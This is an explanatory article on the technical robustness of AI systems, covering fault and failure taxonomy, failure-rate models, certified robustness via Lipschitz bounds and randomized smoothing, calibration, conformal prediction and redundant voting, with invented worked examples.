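# Technical robustness of AI systems: error margins by design, operating conditions and hardware failure

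## What makes an AI system robust, and what counts as inside or outside it?

Technical robustness is how well an AI system maintains its performance when its inputs, surroundings or components differ from normal. For example, a robust camera system in a car still finds the lane markings in heavy rain, and a robust chatbot still answers correctly when one of the chips running it miscalculates. The subject combines work by reliability engineers, who have long studied how machines and computers break down, and machine-learning researchers, who have found that models with excellent test scores can do badly on data only slightly different from their training data. Attackers can exploit such weaknesses, but bad weather, a worn sensor or a faulty memory cell can also expose them.

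In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) reviewed the 126 cases then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news reports. They linked 72 of these cases to reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. News outlets are more likely to report serious cases, so that share is a poor guide to how often an ordinary malfunction hurts someone.

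### Weights, training and stored numbers

Most current AI systems use a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian". The network multiplies by numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. During use, or inference, the network processes new inputs while its weights normally stay fixed.

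Computers usually hold the weights and the intermediate results as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of exponent bits gives a power of two, and a group of fraction bits gives the digits. The common 32-bit format has 1, 8 and 23 of these, and an ordinary number in it has the value

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

where "1.fraction" is a binary number between 1 and 2. Take 0.75, which equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹. Its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 126, and its fraction bits encode the half. The bits matter very unequally. Flipping the last fraction bit changes 0.75 by about 0.00000006, whereas flipping the first exponent bit turns it into roughly 2.6 × 10³⁸. Many models use 16-bit or still smaller formats, which save memory and time at the price of a coarser fraction, a narrower range of exponents, or both.

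### From fault to failure

Suppose a stray particle flips a bit in the memory that holds a weight. Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines. The fault is the cause, here the disturbance in the memory cell. The wrong weight is an error, a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs only when the service the user receives departs from correct service, for instance when the system reports a shadow where a pedestrian is standing.

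Many errors never cause a failure. Whether one does depends partly on the system's structure, especially its redundancy. Engineers add redundancy deliberately, but Avižienis and colleagues think it is hard, if not impossible, to build a system without any, so some protection is unintentional. Whether an error causes a failure also depends on what the system does, because the program may never use the wrong value or may overwrite it first.

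A fault can also lie dormant for years. A standard example is a programming mistake in a branch of the code that no input has yet reached. Gaps in a model's training are similar. If a driving system's training images included no overturned lorry, the system has that defect from the day of release, but the defect causes no failure until the system encounters one.

Failure is harder to define for a learned model than for a pocket calculator. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, so a system can meet its specification and still fail, in which case the specification was at fault. They concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable". Such disputes are almost unavoidable with a neural network that detects pedestrians, because nobody can write down in full what a pedestrian looks like, which is why its developers used examples in the first place. The international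 standards bodies ISO and IEC (2023) acknowledge in ISO/IEC 25059, their quality model for AI systems, that machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in every circumstance and that users should expect some error rate.

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability, in one of their definitions, as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A system can therefore be dependable even if it contains a learned model, since all such models make some errors. A single mislabelled video frame is a failure of a car's image classifier, but to judge whether the car is dependable, we need to know how many such frames occur per hour and how the car responds to them.

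### Reliability, robustness and fault tolerance

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. If T is the time until the first failure, reliability over a period t is R(t) = Pr(T > t). Hong and colleagues regard this attention to time as what distinguishes reliability from related concepts. They prefer to measure time in miles rather than hours for a self-driving car, and in the number of times a program calls it for an algorithm.

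Robustness compares a system's performance under a disturbance with its performance in normal conditions. This differs from accuracy. A classifier that is right 60% of the time in both sunshine and fog is perfectly robust to fog but inaccurate. Robustness also differs from reliability because it is not defined over a period of time. A fruit-sorting machine in a sealed, evenly lit hall may run for years without a failure and still sort badly the first time somebody opens a window.

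Fault tolerance is continued correct service after a component fails. Avižienis and colleagues treat it as one means of making a system dependable, by detecting errors and recovering from them. They list robustness among the qualities a system can have and define it as "dependability with respect to external faults". On that reading, an engineer might add fault tolerance to make a system robust.

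*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) compared the standards and found that they disagree on whether robustness is part of reliability or includes it. In ISO/IEC 25059, robustness is a sub-characteristic of reliability, alongside fault tolerance. In the AI vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) and in TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI (ISO/IEC, 2020), robustness includes reliability, resilience and possibly more, according to the survey, which used a 2021 draft of the vocabulary. ISO/IEC 25059 itself contains traces of both arrangements, because its clause on robustness lists "environmental conditions encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability" among the circumstances that a robust system should withstand.

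National standards bodies voted between December 2025 and March 2026 on a draft second edition of 25059, which CEN, the European standards committee, has circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*. The new edition will not settle the matter, since the draft still places robustness under reliability, next to fault tolerance. CEN lists July 2027 as the publication date.

This difference can matter a good deal to anyone reading a certificate or a contract, because "reliability" includes robustness under one standard and is only a part of robustness under another. For an engineer, the bigger problem is that ISO/IEC define robustness as holding up "under any circumstances", which no one can test. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, fix this by requiring the tester to state the range of input changes and how large a drop in performance is acceptable. The acceptable drop is much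 smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter. Once the tester has specified the disturbance, the permitted loss and the time period, it hardly matters whether the result is labelled robustness or reliability.

Wang and colleagues also suggest a clearer distinction between fault tolerance and robustness. On their reading of the current definitions, fault tolerance deals with anomalies inside the system, and robustness deals with disturbances from outside, especially changes in the data that arrive during use. But they report that some researchers treat a model's own errors, or flaws in its learning program, as matters of robustness. Wang and colleagues leave the question open. The difficulty is more in defining "inside" and "outside" than in defining the two terms.

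### A failure rate with two factors

Hong and colleagues put both sides into one formula. They start from disturbances, which they call interruptive events, and sort them into types: unfamiliar surroundings, noisy data, and so on. Events of type j arrive at a rate λⱼ, which depends on outside conditions x and can change with time t. Each arrival ends in a failure with probability pⱼ, which depends on internal properties z of the system, such as its ability to notice that an input is unlike anything in its training data. The overall failure rate is the sum over all the types:

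λ(t; x, z) = Σⱼ λⱼ(t; x) · pⱼ(z)

They propose a logistic function for the probability: pⱼ = exp(z′βⱼ) / (1 + exp(z′βⱼ)). The function multiplies the system's score on each internal property by a coefficient that expresses how much the property matters for this disturbance, adds up the results, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The hard part is estimating the coefficients βⱼ, which requires data on real or simulated failures. Min, Song and colleagues (2024), an overlapping group of statisticians, restate the model three years later in *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* and add that research on AI reliability still needs more sophisticated models and more test data.

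In an invented example, a delivery robot meets fog 20 times in 1,000 hours of operation, and 5% of those encounters end in a failure. Its distance sensor drops out 4 times in the same period, and 25% of the dropouts end in a failure. Each disturbance therefore causes one failure, although fog is five times as common. The makers can improve the design so that fog causes a failure half as often, or the operator can keep the robot indoors when it is foggy.

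| Case | Failures from fog | Failures from sensor dropouts | Total per 1,000 hours | Chance of 100 hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 20 × 5% = 1 | 4 × 25% = 1 | 2 | 82% |
| Better design for fog | 20 × 2.5% = 0.5 | 4 × 25% = 1 | 1.5 | 86% |
| No operation in fog | 0 × 5% = 0 | 4 × 25% = 1 | 1 | 90% |

The last column converts the failure rate back into reliability. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of running for t hours without one is exp(−λt). At two failures per 1,000 hours, the probability of running for 100 hours without a failure is exp(−0.2), or about 82%.

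Keeping the robot indoors during fog prevents more failures than the better design in this example, but it leaves the robot as vulnerable to fog as before. The operator has narrowed the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Customers get fewer deliveries, and an unforecast fog bank still carries a 5% risk of failure. Internal robustness is how well the system's own design prevents a given disturbance from causing failure, and it corresponds to a small pⱼ in the formula. External robustness is how well the system keeps working across the disturbances that its surroundings and hardware actually bring, so it depends on the whole sum, including how often disturbances arrive. The better design improves both, while keeping the robot out of fog improves only external robustness.

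In their use of the formula, Hong and colleagues leave out chip faults because, they say, traditional reliability methods already handle hardware well. Min and colleagues describe a good example of those methods, a study of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which many neural networks run) in the Titan supercomputer. The statisticians modelled how long each GPU lasted before a memory error or a lost connection to the host processor led to its replacement, and they found that a GPU's position in the machine affected its lifetime. An operator can use such a study to predict when a GPU will need replacing, but not what a neural network will output while a GPU is producing wrong numbers undetected. Hong and colleagues themselves name the effect of hardware errors on software as one of the new challenges.

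Adding chip faults to the sum therefore extends their model, though the extension is easy to write down. If wrong values reach the robot's network 10 times in 1,000 hours and 1% of them change what the robot does, the total rises from 2 failures to 2.1. The arrival rate would depend on factors such as temperature and the chip's age. The probability would depend on how much the network's arithmetic reduces the errors, and on any checks on the results.

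The formula has other weaknesses, with or without chips. It adds up the disturbances as if each acted alone. But if the robot relies on its distance sensor when fog blocks the camera's view, a dropout during fog may be almost certain to cause disaster, and neither the 5% nor the 25% reflects this. An analyst can enter "dropout in fog" as a separate disturbance, but only if somebody thinks of it. The internal properties z also have no time index, although Hong and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that models can deteriorate after deployment.

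A learned model also makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. Classical models of software reliability assume that testers find bugs one by one until almost none remain. Hong and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for AI, because an AI algorithm may contain intrinsic errors that testing cannot remove. They cite a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen with two streams of failures, one that declines over time and one that continues at a constant rate. The simplest way to include these errors in the formula above is to count ordinary inputs as another type of event, with a very high arrival rate and a very low probability of failure.

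### Where the boundary runs

Before anyone can fill in x and z, they have to decide what the system is. Avižienis and colleagues define a system as an entity that interacts with other entities. Those other entities are its environment, and the system boundary is where the two meet. They add that each component is itself a system with its own components, down to the level where the analyst is no longer interested in further detail. When a component fails, its failure is a fault for whatever contains it or depends on it.

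When a defective circuit in the delivery robot's chip causes a multiplication error, the defect is a fault inside the chip, and the wrong product it outputs is the chip's failure. The fault is external to the neural network that receives this number, because the chip is part of the network's environment, but internal to the robot, which contains both. The manager of a warehouse with forty robots may regard one stopped robot as a component fault that the other thirty-nine can cover.

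Whether a remedy counts as internal or external also depends on which system is meant. Suppose the makers add a second chip that repeats each calculation and stops the robot safely if the results differ. This increases the robot's internal robustness to chip faults. The network itself is unchanged but receives fewer wrong numbers, so the improvement is external to it. A statement such as "80% of failures had external causes" is therefore unclear unless the speaker names the system. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by covering both internal and external causes, as the European Union did in its AI Act with the phrase "within the system or the environment".

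Even with the boundary fixed, few failures have causes on only one side of it. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows the external one to do harm. For example, radiation from outside upsets a memory chip that lacks shielding. Likewise, because the formula multiplies λⱼ by pⱼ, fog causes failures only if it occurs (λⱼ > 0) and the system is vulnerable to it (pⱼ > 0). It is therefore less useful to ask whether the fog or the design caused the crash than to ask which of them somebody could have changed, and at what cost.

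If the makers stated that the robot was not for use in fog, a lack of foggy images in its training data is hardly a defect, and the fault lies with whoever sent it out in fog. But if fog is common where they sell the robot, the statement itself may be the fault. Avižienis and colleagues say that a specification should name the conditions of use and the kinds of fault to expect, and they count any omission from it as a fault too.

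Training data are the hardest part to classify as inside or outside the system. Wang and colleagues treat data as a component of an AI system, so poor training data are an internal problem, close to fault tolerance, while changes in the data met during use are external and a matter of robustness. Hong and colleagues place the training set outside the system, as something that helps define the operating environment. An object absent from the training set is then outside the environment for which the system was intended. Both choices are defensible, so it is hard to classify distribution shift, the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, as internal or external. Any type of distribution shift can be closed by changing either the training data or the conditions of use. For example, the robot's makers can add foggy images to the training set, or the operator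 can avoid fog.

How a failure rate divides into an arrival rate and a failure probability depends on what the analyst counts as a disturbance. Suppose the makers retrain the robot on foggy images, and failures from fog fall from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 hours. An analyst who counts every fog will record 20 arrivals, each with a 2.5% chance of failure, and will attribute the improvement to the design. Another analyst counts only fog thicker than any in the training images. All 20 encounters met that definition before the retraining, but only 10 do now, each still with a 5% chance of failure, and the other 10 cause no failures. This analyst records fewer disturbances and an unchanged design, although both analysts calculate the same total of 0.5 failures. Arrival rates and failure probabilities from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies counted the same thing as a disturbance.

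## What is an error margin in a learned model, and how is it measured?

The chance that a disturbance causes a failure depends on how much room for error the design leaves. Engineers use "margin" in two senses. An error margin is how far an output may be from the truth, and a safety margin is how far a system's operating conditions are from the point at which it fails. Designers try to reduce the first and increase the second. If a delivery robot measures distances to within 10 cm and stops when its sensor reads 50 cm to the wall, its error margin is 10 cm and its safety margin is at least 40 cm. A more accurate sensor would reduce the error margin and so raise the minimum safety margin.

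The basic measure for a classifier is its error rate. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, define a model's true error as the probability of a wrong answer on a case drawn at random from the full range of cases. Nobody knows that full range, so developers estimate the true error from test cases kept out of training. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) proves that, for a yes-or-no classifier, the true error equals the probability of failure on each use. If a safety analysis allows one wrong answer in 10,000, the true error must be 0.01% or less.

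### Safety factors for models

If a lift cable breaks at 5,000 kg and its designers planned for a load of 1,000 kg, its safety factor is 5,000/1,000 = 5 and its safety margin is 4,000 kg. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) apply these safety reserves to learned models, as one of four strategies from general safety engineering.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard altogether, as when airship builders avoid hydrogen. For a model, this means omitting input features that do not cause the outcome, or using a model simple enough for people to read. Safety reserves are factors and margins like the cable's. Safe fail means that a system does no harm when it stops working, as with an electrical fuse. A model can fail safely by declining to answer when its confidence is low. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the machine, such as audits and posted warnings.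 For machine learning, Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, suggests software that guides non-specialists through setting up a model, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect.

To define a reserve for a model, Varshney and Alemzadeh start from its risk R, the average cost of its errors. If every wrong answer costs 1 and every right answer 0, the risk is simply the error rate. The risk of a model h depends on conditions θ that its developers do not know in advance, such as the weather. R*(θ) is the lowest risk that any model could achieve if its developers had known θ. The developers then try to keep one of these two quantities small:

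max over θ of R(h,θ) / R*(θ)

max over θ of [R(h,θ) − R*(θ)]

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin, but for a model larger values are worse. A large safety factor is good for a cable because it compares strengths, whereas the model's ratio compares errors.

In an invented example, the best achievable error is 2% in clear weather and 4% in rain.

| Model | Error in clear weather | Error in rain | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
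|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% | 3 | 8 points |
| B | 3% | 6% | 1.5 | 2 points |

Model A is better in clear weather, but B is better on both worst-case measures. Ordinary training minimises the average error. If it rains 10% of the time, A averages 3.0% and B 3.3%, so training would favour A. B would have the lower average only if it rained more than one-seventh of the time.

The ratio can be large even when the difference is small. If the best achievable error in clear weather were 0.1% and a model's error were 0.5%, the ratio would be 5, but the model would make only four extra mistakes per 1,000 images. The difference is usually the better guide to safety because it counts those extra mistakes. The ratio is more useful for finding conditions in which a model falls far short of what is possible.

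Both measures are hard to apply. Nobody knows R*, so engineers substitute the best result achieved so far, which makes a model look closer to ideal than it is. They also have to list the conditions, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that safety factors protect only against anticipated failures. This is arguably a bigger problem for models than for cables, because spare strength in a cable helps whatever the extra weight is, but a model that copes well with rain may have no reserve against low sun.

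Even a correct average error rate can mislead if the model makes few predictions. Varshney notes that when doctors use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, the maximum error matters more than the average. With a true error rate of 2% and 50 patients, we expect one wrong diagnosis, but the chance of three or more is about 8%.

The terminology is not settled. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) uses "safety margin" for the difference between a model's performance in training and on the road. A smaller margin is better under this definition, so it is useful to check how each margin is defined before comparing published figures.

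### How far an input can move before the answer changes

We can also measure a safety margin around a single input. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. Suppose "pedestrian" leads the next label by a gap m, and this gap changes by at most L for each unit the input moves. After the input moves a distance d, the gap is at least m − Ld. This is positive as long as d is less than m/L, so the label cannot change within that distance. With a gap of 0.5 and L = 2, the label cannot change if the input moves less than 0.25.

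For images, researchers often write each pixel as a number between 0 and 1 and define the distance between two images as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

L is a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the method, defines L for the whole list of scores rather than for the gap. The guaranteed distance is then m/(√2·L), because the leading score can fall while the runner-up rises. The tutorial calls this distance a certificate, and computing it takes only one run of the network.

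A large gap is weak evidence of a large error margin if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one small photograph. In ResNet-56, an ordinary network, the leading label was ahead by 10.2, yet the gap vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph.

Ordinary training leaves L unknown. Multiplying together the most that each layer can amplify a change gives an upper bound on L, but the bound is usually far too high to be useful. For example, fifty layers that each amplify a change by at most 1.2 give a bound of about 9,100. Designers therefore build layers that cannot amplify changes at all, often from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They also have to train the network to produce large gaps, or the certificates will be valid but close to zero.

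Randomized smoothing is an alternative that works with any classifier. The computer adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the leading label has probability pA, the runner-up has pB, and the noise has standard deviation σ, Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% raises R to 1.16. The method works because a small change in the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Brau and colleagues show that this is the m/L rule again, with Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) as the gap and L = 2/σ.

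More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also hides detail in the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of undisturbed images correctly with σ = 0.25, but only 44% with σ = 1.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because the vote only estimates pA and a cautious estimate requires many copies. If all 1,000 copies agree, we can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is 1.91. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

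### What current certificates achieve

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and whose classification is guaranteed not to change within a given radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with L = 1 and up to two billion weights. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) instead limits how much each pixel can change but allows all pixels to change at once. Both papers used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

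| Images | Changes covered | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | distance 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | distance 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | distance 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels per pixel | 79.2% | 65.1% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
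| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per pixel | 53.7% | 35.8% | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |

An older network called SortNet beat the last figure, reaching 40.4% at 8 levels. Given enough computation, smoothing still does better on ImageNet. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, measured a certified accuracy of 56.1% at distance 0.14, with 2,000 runs of the network per image. Some researchers first remove the added noise with an image-generating model, but this can distort the picture when the noise is strong. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that retraining the classifier to allow for such distortion raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at distance 1.25.

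A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. In the smoothing test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, 70.1% of the images received a certificate, and about 14% of all images received one for a wrong answer.

The radii are also tiny compared with the effects of weather. Brightening a standard 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet picture by one level out of 255 moves it by about 1.5, because the small changes to some 150,000 numbers add up. This is more than either ImageNet radius in the table. Most classifiers will give the same answer after such a change, but the certificate does not guarantee it. Certificates protect against the worst possible change of a given size, which rarely occurs by chance, and they are a poor measure of how well a car's camera will work in fog.

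Software errors can invalidate a certificate too. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at distance 1.58, but changes within that distance altered more of the answers than the certificates allowed. One common shortcut for estimating L approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the radius too large. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also undermine a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

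More data and larger models widen these margins. Hu and colleagues added computer-generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set, and one network's certified accuracy at distance 0.42 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%. According to Brau and colleagues, other researchers found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain requires twice as much additional data as the one before. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have benefited least from Lipschitz methods. Their attention layers, which weigh the parts of an input against each other, have no finite L, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of older image networks.

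### Confidence scores and calibration

Users often want to know how likely an answer is to be right, which a certificate does not show. Most classifiers convert their scores into percentages that look like probabilities. A model is calibrated if those percentages match how often it is right, so about 90% of its predictions at 90% confidence are correct. To check this, developers group predictions on held-out data by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

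Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues note. One remedy they mention is temperature scaling, which divides every score z by a number T before the conversion:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose an image scores 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "shadow". With T = 1, the model assigns "pedestrian" a probability of 95%. If answers with that probability are right only 82% of the time on held-out images, setting T = 2 lowers the probability to 82%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier makes as many mistakes as before, but its users can better estimate how many to expect.

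### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an error margin with a guaranteed success rate. The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The most common version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a model that predicts how many minutes a delivery will take:

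1. The developers set aside 999 past deliveries that they did not use in training.
2. For each one, they calculate the size of the model's error in minutes.
3. They sort the 999 errors and, for 95% coverage, take number (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 3.9 minutes.
4. For each new delivery, they report the prediction plus or minus 3.9 minutes. A prediction of 20 minutes becomes 16.1 to 23.9.

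*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the short proof. If the new delivery is of the same kind as the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 1,000th, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. If there are no ties, coverage also has an upper limit, which *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives as the target plus 1/(n + 1), or 95.1% with 999 old deliveries.

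For a classifier, the error score can be 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If the threshold is 0.7, the system reports every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model assigns an image probabilities of 0.60 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and 0.05 for "lorry", the system reports "pedestrian or cyclist".

*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that coverage depends on whether the new case is comparable with the calibration cases, not on whether the model is correct. The guarantee therefore holds even for a bad model, but the intervals are wide. Interval width is a useful measure of the error margin because two models with the same coverage differ only in how precise their intervals are.

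Suppose delivery times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the model just predicts the average of past trips. With 4 past trips, a 95% interval is about ±4.4 minutes. With 100 it is ±3.94, and more trips can't bring it below ±3.92 because delivery times vary from trip to trip. But if queues at the lifts account for three-quarters of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), a model that receives data on the queues could cut the variance from 4 to 1, the standard deviation to 1 minute and the interval to about ±2 minutes.

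More calibration data, by contrast, do not systematically narrow the interval, but they make coverage more stable from one calibration set to the next (*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, 2026). For a 95% target, actual coverage will usually lie between about 93.5% and 96.5% with 999 calibration cases, but may well be 91% with 99. With fewer than 19, the rule requires an error larger than any in the calibration set, so the interval becomes infinite.

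Zargarbashi and colleagues used a related method to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. They replaced the slow certificate with a quick check and used calibration images to set its strictness, with an allowance for disturbed inputs. They aimed for at most 5% of images to pass the check even though a disturbance had changed the answer, and observed 2.3%. The number of runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, while the share of images with a certificate fell from 70.1% to 56.1%. The guarantee holds on average over many images rather than for each one, which may be acceptable for sorting photographs but is harder to defend for a surgical robot.

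### Where the guarantees run out

Coverage is an average over all cases. If 90% of deliveries take place in dry weather with 98% coverage and 10% in rain with 68%, the overall coverage is 95%. A customer who orders only when it rains gets 68% coverage, far below the overall figure. *A Gentle Introduction* cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data.

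Calibrating each group separately is a partial remedy. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) does this for each answer class in language models that classify text. This works well for a few large groups, but each group needs enough cases of its own, and someone has to decide in advance which groups matter.

The calibration cases and the new case must also be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Deliveries from July and a delivery in January are not exchangeable if snow slows the robot down. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, developers also break this condition if they calibrate only on cases the model got right.

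Weighted conformal methods deal with some of these changes. If 10% of the calibration trips were in rain but half of the new ones will be, the developers count each rainy trip nine times as much as a dry one when they set the threshold. They need to know how the mix has changed, and weighting doesn't help if the calibration set contains no rainy trips.

Adaptive methods adjust the interval during use. After each case t, the system updates its permitted error rate αₜ by the rule

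αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where α is the target of 5%, γ sets the speed, and missₜ is 1 if the truth fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.0095 and so widens the next interval, while a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore balances 19 successes, and the long-run miss rate settles at 5% even if conditions keep changing. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) applies the adaptive approach to models on quantum computers. The system has to learn the true answer soon after each prediction, however, which is easy for delivery times and often impossible for medical diagnoses. It may also miss many times in a row when the first snow falls, since the guarantee covers only the long run.

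Distance from the decision boundary, the line at which a classifier's answer changes, is a similarly weak measure of safety where training data are missing. Engineers often treat distant inputs as safe. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept this where training data are plentiful, because the boundary then runs through the region where the classes really overlap. Where there are no training data, the boundary's position depends on the form of the model rather than on evidence, and they call distance from it "fairly meaningless". A simple linear classifier assigns higher confidence to inputs further from the boundary, so its confidence may be highest for an object unlike anything in its training data. They recommend sending inputs with rare combinations of features to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

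### Error margins for language models

A language model can word an answer in endless ways, so a list of possible labels is of little use. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* describes and tries to improve conformal factuality, which applies conformal prediction to individual claims. A program splits the answer into factual claims, estimates how likely each one is to be wrong, and deletes those above a threshold. The developers set the threshold using past answers whose claims they have checked, so that the remaining claims are all correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

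The program could meet any target by deleting everything, so the guarantee is of little use unless we also know how much of the answer remains. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this loss of useful content as a known problem, along with reliability that varies by topic. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses an adaptive form of the filter, but its guarantee still holds only on average over questions. A user who asks only about obscure drugs may therefore see false claims at a far higher rate than the stated one.

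Errors also accumulate when several models work in sequence. If a system finds a document, extracts a figure and then writes a summary, and each step has 95% coverage, all three may succeed together only 85% of the time. *PASC* (2026) calibrates for joint coverage, so that the stated rate applies to the whole sequence rather than to each step alone.

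## How do redundancy, abstention and fallback keep an error from becoming a failure?

Even a model with a small error margin is sometimes wrong, and whether the error harms users depends on the rest of the system. Designers can have several components vote, so that the others overrule a wrong output. They can also have the model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, or have a simpler backup take over. These safeguards don't help if whatever caused the model's error also disables them.

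### Voting and common causes

Suppose three components each give a wrong output 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote goes wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same case. With p as the error rate, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.03%

Suppose that a tenth of each component's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a drop in the supply voltage. That cause alone makes the vote wrong in 0.1% of cases. The other errors, at 0.9% per component, produce a wrong majority in about 0.024% of cases. The total is about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent errors. When redundant parts fail together for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

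| Number of voters | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Two more voters almost eliminate the independent part, but no number of voters can bring the total below 0.1%.

Averaging has a similar limit. Suppose n sensors measure the same distance, each with an error of variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). As *Hear Both Sides* (2026) shows, the variance of the sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

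σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If each sensor has a standard deviation of 10 cm and ρ is 0.4, averaging three sensors reduces the standard deviation to 7.7 cm and averaging nine reduces it to 6.8 cm, but even an unlimited number would leave 6.3 cm. Nine independent sensors would reach 3.3 cm. According to *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026), a finance paper that uses the same formula, adding a member to a group of n reduces the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/(n(n + 1)). Here, the second sensor removes 30 cm² of variance and the tenth less than 1 cm². Averaging also doesn't reduce a constant shared error, such as the error that would result if the factory mounted every sensor 5 cm too far forward.

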